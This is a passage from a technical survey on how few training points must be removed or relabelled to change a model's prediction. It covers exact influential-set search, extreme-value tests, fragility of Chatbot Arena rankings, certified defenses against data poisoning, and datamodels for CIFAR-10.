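In a regression with one feature and no intercept, the prediction for a test point with input x₀ is x₀β, so it crosses a threshold t exactly when the slope β crosses t/x₀. For example, with an input of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, the prediction flips when the slope passes 0.25. All test points with positive inputs therefore share the same most influential sets and differ only in how far the slope has to move.

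### The exact effect as a ratio

Konrad and Kuschnig showed how to find the exact most influential set of a given size in this kind of regression without trying every subset.

Their starting point is the exact deletion formula that explained the gap in the 100-point example. For a set S, it is

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{W(S)}{G(S)},\qquad W(S)=\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i,\qquad G(S)=\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2$$

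Here rᵢ is the residual of point i under the original fit. At the fitted slope, the products xᵢrᵢ sum to zero over the whole data set. Deleting S removes W(S) from that sum, leaving −W(S). Lowering the slope by one unit adds G(S) to the remaining sum, so lowering it by W(S)/G(S) returns the sum to zero and gives the slope that retraining would produce.

The numerator is the removed *score*, the deleted points' combined pull on the slope. The denominator is the *curvature* that remains after the deletion. Removing a set can therefore have a large effect because its combined score is large or because little curvature remains without it. Influence ranking reflects only the score, since it divides every point's score by the same total curvature.

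In an example with five points, each point has a score w = xr and a curvature c = x². The curvatures sum to 20, and the fitted slope is 1.

| Point | Score w | Curvature c | Influence estimate of the drop in slope | Exact drop, removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D | −6 | 2.5 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| E | −6 | 2.5 | −0.30 | −0.34 |

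If two points can be removed, influence ranking picks A and B. Their combined score is 9, and removing them leaves a curvature of 13, so the slope falls by 9/13, or 0.69, and stays positive at 0.31. Ranking by the exact single effects picks the same pair. B and C have a combined score of only 7, but removing them leaves a curvature of 6, so the slope falls by 7/6, or 1.17, and becomes negative.

### Dinkelbach's method

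Comparing all ten pairs is easy here, but a large data set has too many combinations to compare. Sorting the points does not work directly, because what a point contributes to the ratio depends on which other points are removed with it. Konrad and Kuschnig instead use a method for maximising ratios that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967.

The method starts from a guess η for the largest possible ratio. A set beats this guess exactly when W(S) − ηG(S) is positive. Writing T for the total curvature gives

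$$W(S)-\eta\,G(S)=\sum_{i\in S}(w_i+\eta c_i)-\eta T$$

The last term is the same for every set, and the rest is a sum over the points in S, so the k points with the largest values of wᵢ + ηcᵢ maximise the expression over all sets of size k. The ratio for that set becomes the new guess, and the process repeats until the set stops changing.

| Round | Guess η | A | B | C | D and E | Points chosen | New ratio |
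|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −6 | A, B | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 5.69 | 8.15 | 8.54 | −4.27 | B, C | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 6.17 | 11.00 | 12.33 | −3.08 | B, C | 1.17 |

When the guess is zero, curvature does not count, so the first round reproduces the influence ranking. Once the guess is positive, points with high curvature move up the ranking, because deleting them magnifies the effect of the other deletions.

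The result is optimal. Suppose the current guess η is the ratio of some set, and another set of the same size has a higher ratio. That set makes W − ηG positive, so the maximum of W − ηG is also positive, and the set that attains it must have a ratio above η. The ratio therefore rises in every round until no better set exists, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many sets. The argument requires only that some curvature remains after every possible deletion of size k.

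Running the search for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the sign flips gives the removal number. In the example, the largest drop from removing one point is 0.29, which is too small to flip the sign. Removing two points does flip it, so the upper and lower bounds are both 2. Each run can start from the ratio found for the previous size, which saves rounds.

Adaptive greedy search would also have solved this example, by removing B and then C. It failed on the earlier regression with identical twins, where it removed the near point first and needed three deletions. On that regression, Dinkelbach's method first selects the near point and one twin, whose joint removal lowers the slope by 0.30. In the second round it selects both twins instead, and removing them lowers the slope by 0.43 and flips its sign.

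### What the exact search found

Konrad and Kuschnig compared the algorithm with full enumeration on simulated data sets of up to 50 points, removing up to three points. In more than 10,000 simulations of each design, the algorithm always found the best set to remove, while greedy search sometimes did not.

The exact search is also fast. Choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than 200 milliseconds on a single processor thread. Across all sizes in that benchmark, the search took a median of three rounds and never more than six. The paper's implementation of greedy search needed about 200 milliseconds to pick 50 points out of 10,000.

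In the microcredit trials, removing one household reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two countries, and removing at most 15 reversed it in each of the seven. Broderick and colleagues had needed to remove 16 in Mongolia, so their counts were already close. Influence ranking has an advantage in these trials because households in the same group have the same leverage, but it can still give the wrong number of households to remove from each group.

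The best sets were often not *nested*, meaning that the best set of k + 1 households did not contain the best set of k. In the twins example, the best single point to delete is the near point, but the best pair to delete does not include it. Greedy search never puts a point back, so once it has deleted the near point, it cannot reach the best pair.

For sets that raise the estimated effect in Mongolia, switches were frequent, but greedy search stayed close to the largest possible change, even as its sets overlapped less with the best ones. For sets that lower the effect, greedy search never recovered from one switch, and its gap from the largest possible change kept growing. This was its worst failure, but it doesn't affect the search for a sign reversal, because the original Mongolian estimate was negative and reversing its sign means raising it.

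Konrad and Kuschnig also studied individual predictions for three pairs of English sentences, using a dataset of 5,749 pairs with similarity scores from 0 to 1. A language model with fixed parameters turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a regression predicted each pair's score from the cosine similarity of its two lists.

| Sentence pair | Cosine similarity | Predicted score | Range after removing 5,000 pairs | Removals that push the prediction above 1 |
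|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated outdoor scenes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 | none found |
| Reports on a drug study | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 to 1.02 | 4,211 |
| Headlines about Romney and Ryan | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.41 to 1.43 | 2,545 |

They describe the predictions for the second and third pairs as substantially sensitive. But pushing even the most sensitive one above 1 requires removing 44% of the training data, so it is hardly fragile. The differences between the pairs also mostly follow from how the predictions are calculated. Each prediction is the same slope multiplied by a different cosine similarity, so the same deletions move all three, and the prediction with the largest cosine similarity moves most.

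### Where the exactness ends

The proof covers least squares with one variable. Most regressions also have an intercept and other features, which Konrad and Kuschnig handle by *residualising*. They subtract from the outcome and the variable of interest whatever the other features predict, then run a one-variable regression on what is left. The search is exact for these adjusted data, but it keeps the adjustment fixed while it deletes points, whereas full retraining would recalculate it.

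The difference is small in the microcredit trials. Suppose a trial has 500 households in each group and someone deletes 15 from the group with access to loans. In a full refit, the change in the estimate is the sum of the deleted residuals divided by 485. With the adjustment fixed, the divisor is 492.5, which makes the computed change about 1.5% too small. An exact search avoids this error when the estimate compares two averages, because the best set to delete always consists of the most extreme households from each group. The search only has to try every way of splitting k deletions between the groups, which takes k + 1 refits.

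The error can be much larger when the slope of a fitted line can change. In the earlier ten-point example of cancellation, the prediction at input 0 is the intercept, and removing the right-hand end point changes it from 0.4 to −0.044. If we adjust for the slope once and then hold that adjustment fixed, the same removal appears to change the prediction only to 0.178. An exact search on the adjusted data would give three as the number of removals needed to flip the sign, when one is enough. The retraining check is still necessary, and in such a case an optimal result on the adjusted data doesn't establish the removal number of the full model.

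Konrad and Kuschnig prove a weaker result for adjustment with a flexible machine-learning model. If the adjustment is accurate enough, the size of the largest effect for a fixed k approaches its value under perfect adjustment as the sample grows. Recovering the right set also requires a clear gap between the best set and the second best. The method does not apply to logistic regression, because the curvature changes with the parameters and the effect of a deletion is no longer a ratio of two sums.

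### When is the influence excessive?

An exact search returns the most extreme set among trillions, so it is likely to find a large effect even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets*, also by Konrad and Kuschnig, presents a test for whether the effect is larger than chance would produce.

The test relies on extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random quantities. If the data have heavy tails and the set size stays fixed as the sample grows, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, where very large values are not very rare. If the tails are light, or the set grows slowly with the sample, it follows a Gumbel distribution, where they are far rarer.

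To apply the test, an analyst first estimates how heavy the tails are and chooses between the two distributions. The analyst then sets the suspicious points aside, splits the rest of the data into blocks, and finds the largest influence within each block. The chosen distribution is fitted to these maxima, which show what is normal, and corrected for the smaller size of the blocks. It then gives the probability of an influence at least as large as the one observed.

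The test can classify a sign flip as normal and a smaller change as excessive. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 points changed one coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, a significant effect of the opposite sign, but this change was within the test's normal range. Removing 17 points roughly halved the coefficient, to −0.022, and that change was excessive under the test (p = 0.019). Only 378 students belonged to the group that the coefficient describes, so 77 points are a large share of the relevant data.

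It also bears on a disputed finding that rugged terrain, which generally holds back economic development, helped African countries. The Seychelles alone had excessive influence on this estimate (p < 0.001), but the Seychelles and Lesotho together did not (p = 0.22), because Lesotho partly offsets the effect of the Seychelles.

The block maxima come from adaptive greedy search. If that search misses the true maximum in some blocks, the normal range will look too narrow and an observed effect will look too unusual. The theory also assumes that inputs and residuals are independent. Konrad and Kuschnig advise investigating an excessive set before deciding whether to exclude it, because it may reflect a real difference between groups rather than an error.

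### Votes that rank language models

The method of Broderick and colleagues has since reached the public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking by giving each model i a score θᵢ and setting the probability that i beats j to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

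This is logistic regression in which each vote is a training point. Model i ranks above model j exactly when the predicted probability that i beats j exceeds one half. Swapping the two models in the ranking is therefore the same as flipping the prediction for a test point that compares them.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They ranked all votes by their influence on the score difference between two models, including votes on other pairs, and then refitted the scores without the selected votes. This took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

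| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
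| Tennis (ATP) | match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena votes date from when two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Both decisive votes were losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are very influential because the fitted model gave them a low probability. GPT-5.1, which the team used as a judge, rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer. That makes them questionable, but dropping only the leader's most surprising losses would bias the ranking in its favour.

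A removal number of 2 among 57,477 votes means the two versions were practically tied. When so few votes separate neighbouring positions, it is reasonable to treat them as equal. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which are meant to allow for this, but Huang and colleagues found cases where, after a small share of votes was dropped, a model no longer held first place alone in those ranks either.

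They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged its answers and its 80 questions were carefully designed. But MT-bench included only six models, and their comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation that a wider gap between first and second place raised the number of votes needed to change the leader. Tennis looks nearly as sturdy when measured by the share of matches needed to change its leader, although that share was only six matches.

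Refitting confirmed all of these swaps, but the counts are upper bounds, so removing fewer than 92 expert votes might also move GPT-4 out of first place on MT-bench.

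## Proofs that no smaller set exists

The influence searches give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest set. A lower bound requires an argument that rules out every set of a given size. The exact one-variable search proves a lower bound for one kind of regression. For nearest-neighbour votes and ridge regression, counting or sorting is enough to prove one.

### Counting the neighbours' votes

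A nearest-neighbour classifier labels the test point by a vote among the K closest training points. Relabelling one of the winner's voters can move its vote to a rival, which narrows the gap between the two by two votes. Relabelling a point outside the K closest has no effect. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) used this in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* to prove that the relabelling number is half the gap, rounded up, if a tie counts as a flip. When five neighbours vote four to one, the gap is three and the relabelling number is two.

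Removal usually takes far more points than relabelling, because the next closest point replaces each deleted one. Suppose the vote is four to one for positive, the next 40 points are also positive, and the two after those are negative. As in the five-neighbour vote of Su and colleagues, at most two of the 44 positives can stay if the prediction is to flip. So 42 points must be removed, although relabelling two is still enough. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on the MNIST digits, where predictions withstood many more removals than replacements.

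*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses binary search to find the smallest sufficient number of removals when K is fixed. But software often chooses K by testing candidate values on held-out parts of the training data. Deleting a point far from the test point can then change K and therefore the vote. The method first tries to prove that the label stays the same under every candidate K. If that fails, it discards the removal sets that cannot change the label and tests the rest.

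With up to 180 training points removed from MNIST, 0.3% of the data, the method proved that 75% of predictions could not change, found removals that changed 23%, and left 2% undecided. With up to 150 removed from CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, it proved that 36% could not change and found removals that changed the other 64%, taking about nine minutes per image. Li and colleagues had first added some corrupted examples to the training data, so the percentages may differ for clean data.

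### Sorting the labels in ridge regression

Ridge regression can serve as a classifier if the labels are 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, write its prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$f(x_t)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i y_i,\qquad \alpha = X(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_t$$

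The weights α depend on the inputs and the penalty λ, but not on the labels. Changing label i from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the prediction by exactly αᵢ, regardless of the other labels, and changing it from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by αᵢ. If αᵢ is negative, the directions are reversed.

| Training point | Label | Weight | Drop in prediction if relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
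| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| E | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The prediction is 0.90, so it flips after a drop of more than 0.40. No single relabelling lowers it that much, but relabelling A and D together lowers it by 0.67, so the relabelling number is two. In general, the relabelling search of Yang, Xu and Yu finds a smallest set if it uses exact effects instead of estimates. At each size, no other set can produce a larger drop than the one the search builds, so the first set to cross the threshold is a smallest one.

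Removal has no such shortcut, because deleting a point changes XᵀX and therefore the weight of every remaining point. How much the prediction drops when point A is deleted depends on whether point B has also been deleted, which is how the twins in the earlier regression masked each other's influence.

Sorting also helps when someone doubts the labels but doesn't know which are wrong. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) ask whether all the versions of a training set that might have existed without its errors and biases would give the same prediction. They answer this exactly for linear models with label errors. In the example above, if any one label may be wrong, the prediction lies between 0.55 and 1.00 and stays positive. If any two may be wrong, it could be as low as 0.23. If only C and E are in doubt, it cannot fall below 0.65.

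Meyer and colleagues found that, under reasonable assumptions about label errors, real data sets contain many test points whose predictions could change. The affected test points varied with the errors they allowed. The relabelling number counts every label as equally open to change, so it can understate how robust a prediction is when most labels are known to be right.

### Voting by separately trained models

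Most models allow neither counting nor sorting, but one can instead build a classifier for which a lower bound is easy to prove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one network on each part and classifies the test point by a vote of the networks. The assignment of a point to a part depends only on that point (for images, on the sum of its pixel values), so deleting one point never moves another to a different part. The method also fixes the order of the data and the random seeds, so an unchanged part always produces the same network.

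Adding or deleting one training point changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the class with the most votes has 30 and the runner-up has 20, moving five votes from the first to the second produces a tie at 25. The prediction therefore withstands any four changes, or five if the tie rule favours the original winner. In the general version, a relabelled point counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A second version, for label changes only, assigns points to parts without using the labels, so a relabelled point counts as one change. It also lets every network use features learned from all the inputs without their labels.

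The table gives the number of changes that the classifier provably withstands on half the test images, counting only images it also classifies correctly.

| Data and type of change | Parts | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, points added or removed | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, points added or removed | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
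| MNIST, labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, points added or removed | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, points added or removed | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, points added or removed | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

Using more parts means more votes must change to flip the prediction, but each network learns from less data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST network trains on 20 images, which is still enough for an accurate vote on digits. On CIFAR-10, even 200 images per network are too few unless the features are learned separately. The best guarantee against removals on CIFAR-10 covers nine of the 50,000 training points, but accuracy is 70%, while ordinary networks exceed 90%.

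*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, any method trained on N examples can withstand only about N/n changes to them. Partition voting would then be optimal up to a constant factor, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible. The constant can still be improved, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the guarantees by using each training point in several networks.

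A vote among nearby training images can do better than partition voting on simple images. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) let every training image within a fixed distance of the test image vote. When an attacker could alter any 1,000 MNIST training examples, the share of test images with guaranteed predictions was 40.8 percentage points higher than with partition voting. But they had given partition voting 2,500 parts, and in its general version each altered example can change two votes, so it could guarantee nothing beyond 625 alterations, however good its networks were. About 15 points of the lead also came from treating several test images jointly, since an attacker must use the same 1,000 alterations against all of them. That raises the guaranteed accuracy over a test set but not the lower bound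 for any one prediction.

### Smoothing over random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain a guarantee by adding random noise to the labels. Their prediction is the one that would win a majority vote if the same model were trained many times, with each label flipped with a small probability q each time. Changing r of the original labels somewhat alters the probability of each noisy training set, but the same sets can still arise. A large majority therefore remains a majority when r is small.

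If a share p of the noisy models votes for the majority class, the prediction withstands any r label changes with

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\!\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

With noise q = 0.3 and a majority share p = 0.99, the bound is 4.8, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand four changes. Raising the share to 0.999999 increases the guarantee to 18 changes. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is zero changes at the first share and three at the second. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given majority, but it also makes large majorities harder to reach. A calculation that needs more computation roughly doubles the number of changes the method can guarantee against.

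Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training the noisy models by using ridge regression on fixed features, where each noisy prediction is a sum of random labels with the same weights. A standard inequality for sums of random variables bounds how often this sum can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the guarantee involves no sampling.

On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier withstood 175 label changes on half the test images, compared with 392 for partition voting. According to Levine and Feizi, its accuracy on the full MNIST data was below 60%, and its guarantee covered fewer than 200 label changes for most images. Its accuracy was higher, at 94.5%, when separating only the digits 1 and 7, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

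The clearest comparison with an undefended model used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. A simple attack that relabelled at most 23 of them flipped more than 99% of the undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier was proven to classify 81.3% of the test images correctly after any 23 label changes. The undefended model was in effect a logistic regression on features from a deep network, so the two models differed in more than the smoothing.

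The smoothing may have contributed little. Label noise moves the weighted sum towards one half but usually doesn't move its average past that point. So when many small weights add up to about one, the smoothed prediction is nearly the same as the ordinary ridge prediction. Sorting the weights would then give the relabelling number directly, whereas smoothing gives only a lower bound.

### Measuring how hard each vote is to change

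The guarantee for partition voting assumes that changing one label is always enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels must change to alter each network's vote. Suppose three networks agree on a class, and changing their votes takes 5, 8 and 20 new labels. The ordinary guarantee covers one changed label. But an attacker must change two of the three votes, which takes at least 13 new labels, so the result withstands 12. With many networks and classes, finding the fewest label changes that would alter the result is a form of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

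To find the number for each part, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a penalised squared loss gives the same predictions as ridge regression with a particular measure of similarity between inputs. The prediction is again a weighted sum of labels, so with two classes, sorting its terms gives the exact relabelling number. They also treat a support vector machine with such a strong penalty that every training point carries the same weight, whatever its label. The size of a point's effect then depends only on its similarity to the test point, so sorting works again.

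When the CIFAR-10 training data was split into ten parts, the predictions for half the correctly classified images were guaranteed to withstand 219 label changes. With 1,000 parts of the same kind, the guarantee fell to 173. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A finer split therefore does not always give a stronger guarantee. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, with different networks and a slightly stricter measure.

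With a single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data, the new method guaranteed some predictions against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, whereas the ordinary guarantee for a vote among 1,000 networks can never exceed 500. In several comparisons, the single model had much better guarantees than a vote among models of the same type. This suggests that splitting the training data among voting models reduced robustness as well as accuracy, at least for strongly penalised models.

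The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A finite network of width w may differ from an infinitely wide one by an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, which can matter for a prediction near the threshold. Two methods published in 2025 show how hard it is to avoid these simplifications. Sabanayagam and co-authors give an exact calculation for wide networks with weaker penalties, but it handles only a few hundred training points. Sosnin and co-authors bound the parameters of finite networks at each training step, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

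### Models trained on all the data

A guarantee for a vote does not apply to a single model trained on the same data. In the earlier regression with 17 points, removing the far point took the prediction from 0.4 to −0.074. Suppose someone splits those points into seven parts, with the far point and the near point in different parts, and fits a line to each. Two lines then give a positive prediction and five give −1. The vote is negative and no single change can reverse it, but removing one point turns the single regression's positive prediction negative. Researchers have found upper bounds for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks by retraining, but these cannot be compared with the lower bounds for voting ensembles.

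For linear regression, it is possible to bound the removal number of the original model. The exact effect of removing a set depends on how strongly the test point weighs each removed point, on their residuals and on their leverages. Taking the worst case of each separately gives a crude limit for every set of k points:

$$|\Delta f(S)|\;\le\;\frac{A_k\,E_k}{1-L_k}$$

Here $L_k$ is the sum of the k highest leverages, and this sum must be below 1. $E_k$ is the square root of the sum of the k largest squared residuals, and $A_k$ is calculated the same way from the quantities $x_t^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$.

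In the 100-point example, those quantities and the leverages are all 1/100, and the largest residuals have size 0.6. For k = 14 the limit is 0.6 × 14/86, or 0.098, less than the drop of 0.1 needed to reach the threshold. This proves, without testing any sets, that the removal number is at least 15. The true number is 21. The bound is lower because the largest residuals belong to negative points, whose removal would raise the prediction.

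The limit becomes useless when there are many features, because the leverages of all the points add up to the number of features. In the regression with 3,895 observations and 211 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.054, so 19 average points bring the sum above 1. The search found a flipping set of well over a hundred points there.

Moitra and Rohatgi get much tighter bounds when there are few features. They allow fractions of observations to be removed and look for the smallest total that brings a coefficient to zero. Removing whole observations is a special case, so this total can't exceed the removal number. Once the other coefficients are fixed, the condition for a least-squares fit is linear in the fractions, so a computer can find the smallest total quickly. Searching over those other coefficients takes most of the computation. With 100 values for each, the grid has 10,000 points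 for three features and ten billion for six.

In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins used general-purpose optimisation software, which worked well in low dimensions. From three dimensions up, ruling out small sets remained the main bottleneck, although a new algorithm based on eigenvalues made some progress. Rubinstein and Hopkins then developed a faster method in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) and obtained useful lower bounds for economic data with hundreds of dimensions. To apply the same calculation to a predicted value, one replaces the coefficient with the model's output on the test point.

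The smallest set is harder to find for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the desired class. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast exact method exists unless P equals NP. To get a lower bound on the number of changes, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. To get an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original training points it misclassifies.

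| Data | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Essays, BERT | 11,678 | 0 | 351 |
| Tweets, word counts | 18,000 | 8 | 4,256 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but the lower bound exceeded 500 training points for 5% of the test points.

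Even those 500 labels are not a lower bound on the relabelling number of a trained classifier. Gupta and colleagues' definition requires a perfect fit to the altered labels, so it also counts every label the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Logistic regression doesn't need a perfect fit, and changing one label may flip a prediction near the threshold. On movie reviews represented by word counts, Gupta and colleagues' upper bound averaged 1,758 labels, while Yang, Xu and Yu's relabelling search on the same reviews returned sets averaging 67 labels.

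## Image classifiers studied by retraining thousands of networks

The proofs above give no useful lower bound for an ordinary deep network trained on all its data, and influence estimates are least reliable for such networks. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of one training set and worked out from the results which training images each prediction depends on. Most of their findings concern CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and planes.

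### Fitting a datamodel

A *datamodel* is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one test image. Its only input is a list of which images were in the network's training set, so it doesn't use their contents.

To build one, Ilyas and colleagues drew a random half of the training set, trained a network on it from scratch, and recorded the network's *margin* on the test image. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. They did this for 300,000 random halves and fitted a linear function to the margins:

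$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i$$

Here $S'$ is the set of training images present, and the weight $\theta_i$ is the amount that image $i$ adds to the predicted margin. The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j)-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

where $m$ is the number of networks and $f(S_j)$ is the margin of the network trained on subset $S_j$. The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes sense if a prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Without this penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks were less accurate than penalised ones fitted to 10,000.

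The study records each network's margin rather than the simpler measure of whether the network was right. Over 30% of the test images were always classified correctly or always misclassified, so correctness gives no variation to fit for them. The margin varies even for those images.

Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so training all 300,000 would take about a week on one such machine. Each network can classify all 10,000 test images, so the same networks can be used for every image.

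Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels on new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each half and averaging their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. They have no good explanation for why a linear function works so well, given how complicated deep network training is.

### Groups of similar images

A linear datamodel assumes that the effects of removing individual training points add up, and this assumption failed badly in the regression examples with twins. Fitting the weights to random halves of the training set avoids part of that problem, because similar images are often missing together.

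Suppose a test image has a margin of 1 if at least one of two near-identical training images is present, and −1 if both are missing. Removing either image alone from the full training set leaves the margin at 1, so a method based on single removals assigns both an influence of zero. Across random halves of the training set, the margin is always 1 when a given image is present and averages 0 when it is missing, because the other image is equally likely to be present or missing. Each image therefore gets a weight of 1, the difference between these averages, and the two weights add up to the true drop of 2 from removing both.

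With ten near-identical images instead of two, a random half of the data omits all nine of the images that resemble a given one only about once in 500 draws. Each weight is then about 0.004, and the datamodel misses the group almost entirely. Training on random tenths of the data would solve this, since a random tenth omits all nine 39% of the time. Each weight would be about 0.77, although the ten weights would add up to far more than the true drop.

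The size of the training subsets therefore determines which groups a datamodel can detect. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated regression, where smaller subsets gave better predictions of the effect of removing large groups and larger subsets did better for small groups. Small subsets work less well for unusual images, because a network trained on a tenth of the data will often get such an image wrong whether or not the few training images that matter are present, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The team used subsets of half the training data for the experiments on flipping CIFAR-10 predictions.

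### Searching for the data support

The *data support* of a test image is the smallest set of training images that must be removed for networks to misclassify it on average, meaning that the mean margin over many training runs is below zero.

The search first ranks the training images by their datamodel weights. It removes the top 10, trains 20 networks on the rest, and averages their margins on the test image. It then does the same for the top 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 1,280, which takes 160 networks in total per test image. Interpolating between these sizes gives the number of removals at which the average margin should reach zero. For example, if the average is 1.5 after 80 removals and −0.5 after 160, the line between them crosses zero at 140.

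When the team removed exactly the interpolated number and retrained, networks misclassified only 67% of the test images on average. Some shortfall is expected, because the interpolation estimates where the average margin reaches zero. At that point small errors in either direction decide whether the prediction flips, so even an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. The team therefore added 20% to every estimate, which would turn 140 images into 168. Retraining then confirmed 92% of these larger estimates as upper bounds on the size of the data support.

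Another version needs no further training. It adds up the weights, starting from the top of the ranking, until their sum exceeds the test image's average margin, as Algorithm 1 does with influence estimates in the text studies. Its counts correlated strongly with those from the full search.

### How many images it takes

Ilyas and colleagues ran the search on 300 random test images, 30 from each class.

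| Change to the training set | Images changed | Share of test predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | fewer than 40 | 20% |
| Removal | fewer than 100 | over 25% |
| Removal | 200 or 250 | about 50% |
| Mislabelling | 35 | 50% |

The paper gives two figures for how many training images must be removed to flip a prediction, for half of the predictions tested. The figure in its summary of results is fewer than 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set. The figure in the detailed account is 250 or fewer, also given as 0.4%, although 0.4% would be 200. The two numbers differ by roughly the 20% that the search adds at the end, so the lower one may be the estimate before that addition.

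For comparison, the team ran the same search with other rankings of the training images. One used similarity in the network's internal features, another used influence functions, and a third used TracIn, which adds up the similarity between the gradients of a training image and the test image at several points during training. Even the best alternative needed more than 600 removals to flip 20% of the predictions, compared with 40 for datamodels, so a set that retraining confirms will flip a prediction can be 15 times larger than another set that also flips it. Retraining confirmed about 60% of the sets from these other rankings, a far smaller share than for datamodels.

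Some of the most fragile predictions may have been wrong before any training data was changed. The networks classified 93% of test images correctly, so a random sample of 300 would include about 20 that they misclassified. If those images stayed in the sample, they make up about a third of the 20% of images with the smallest sets.

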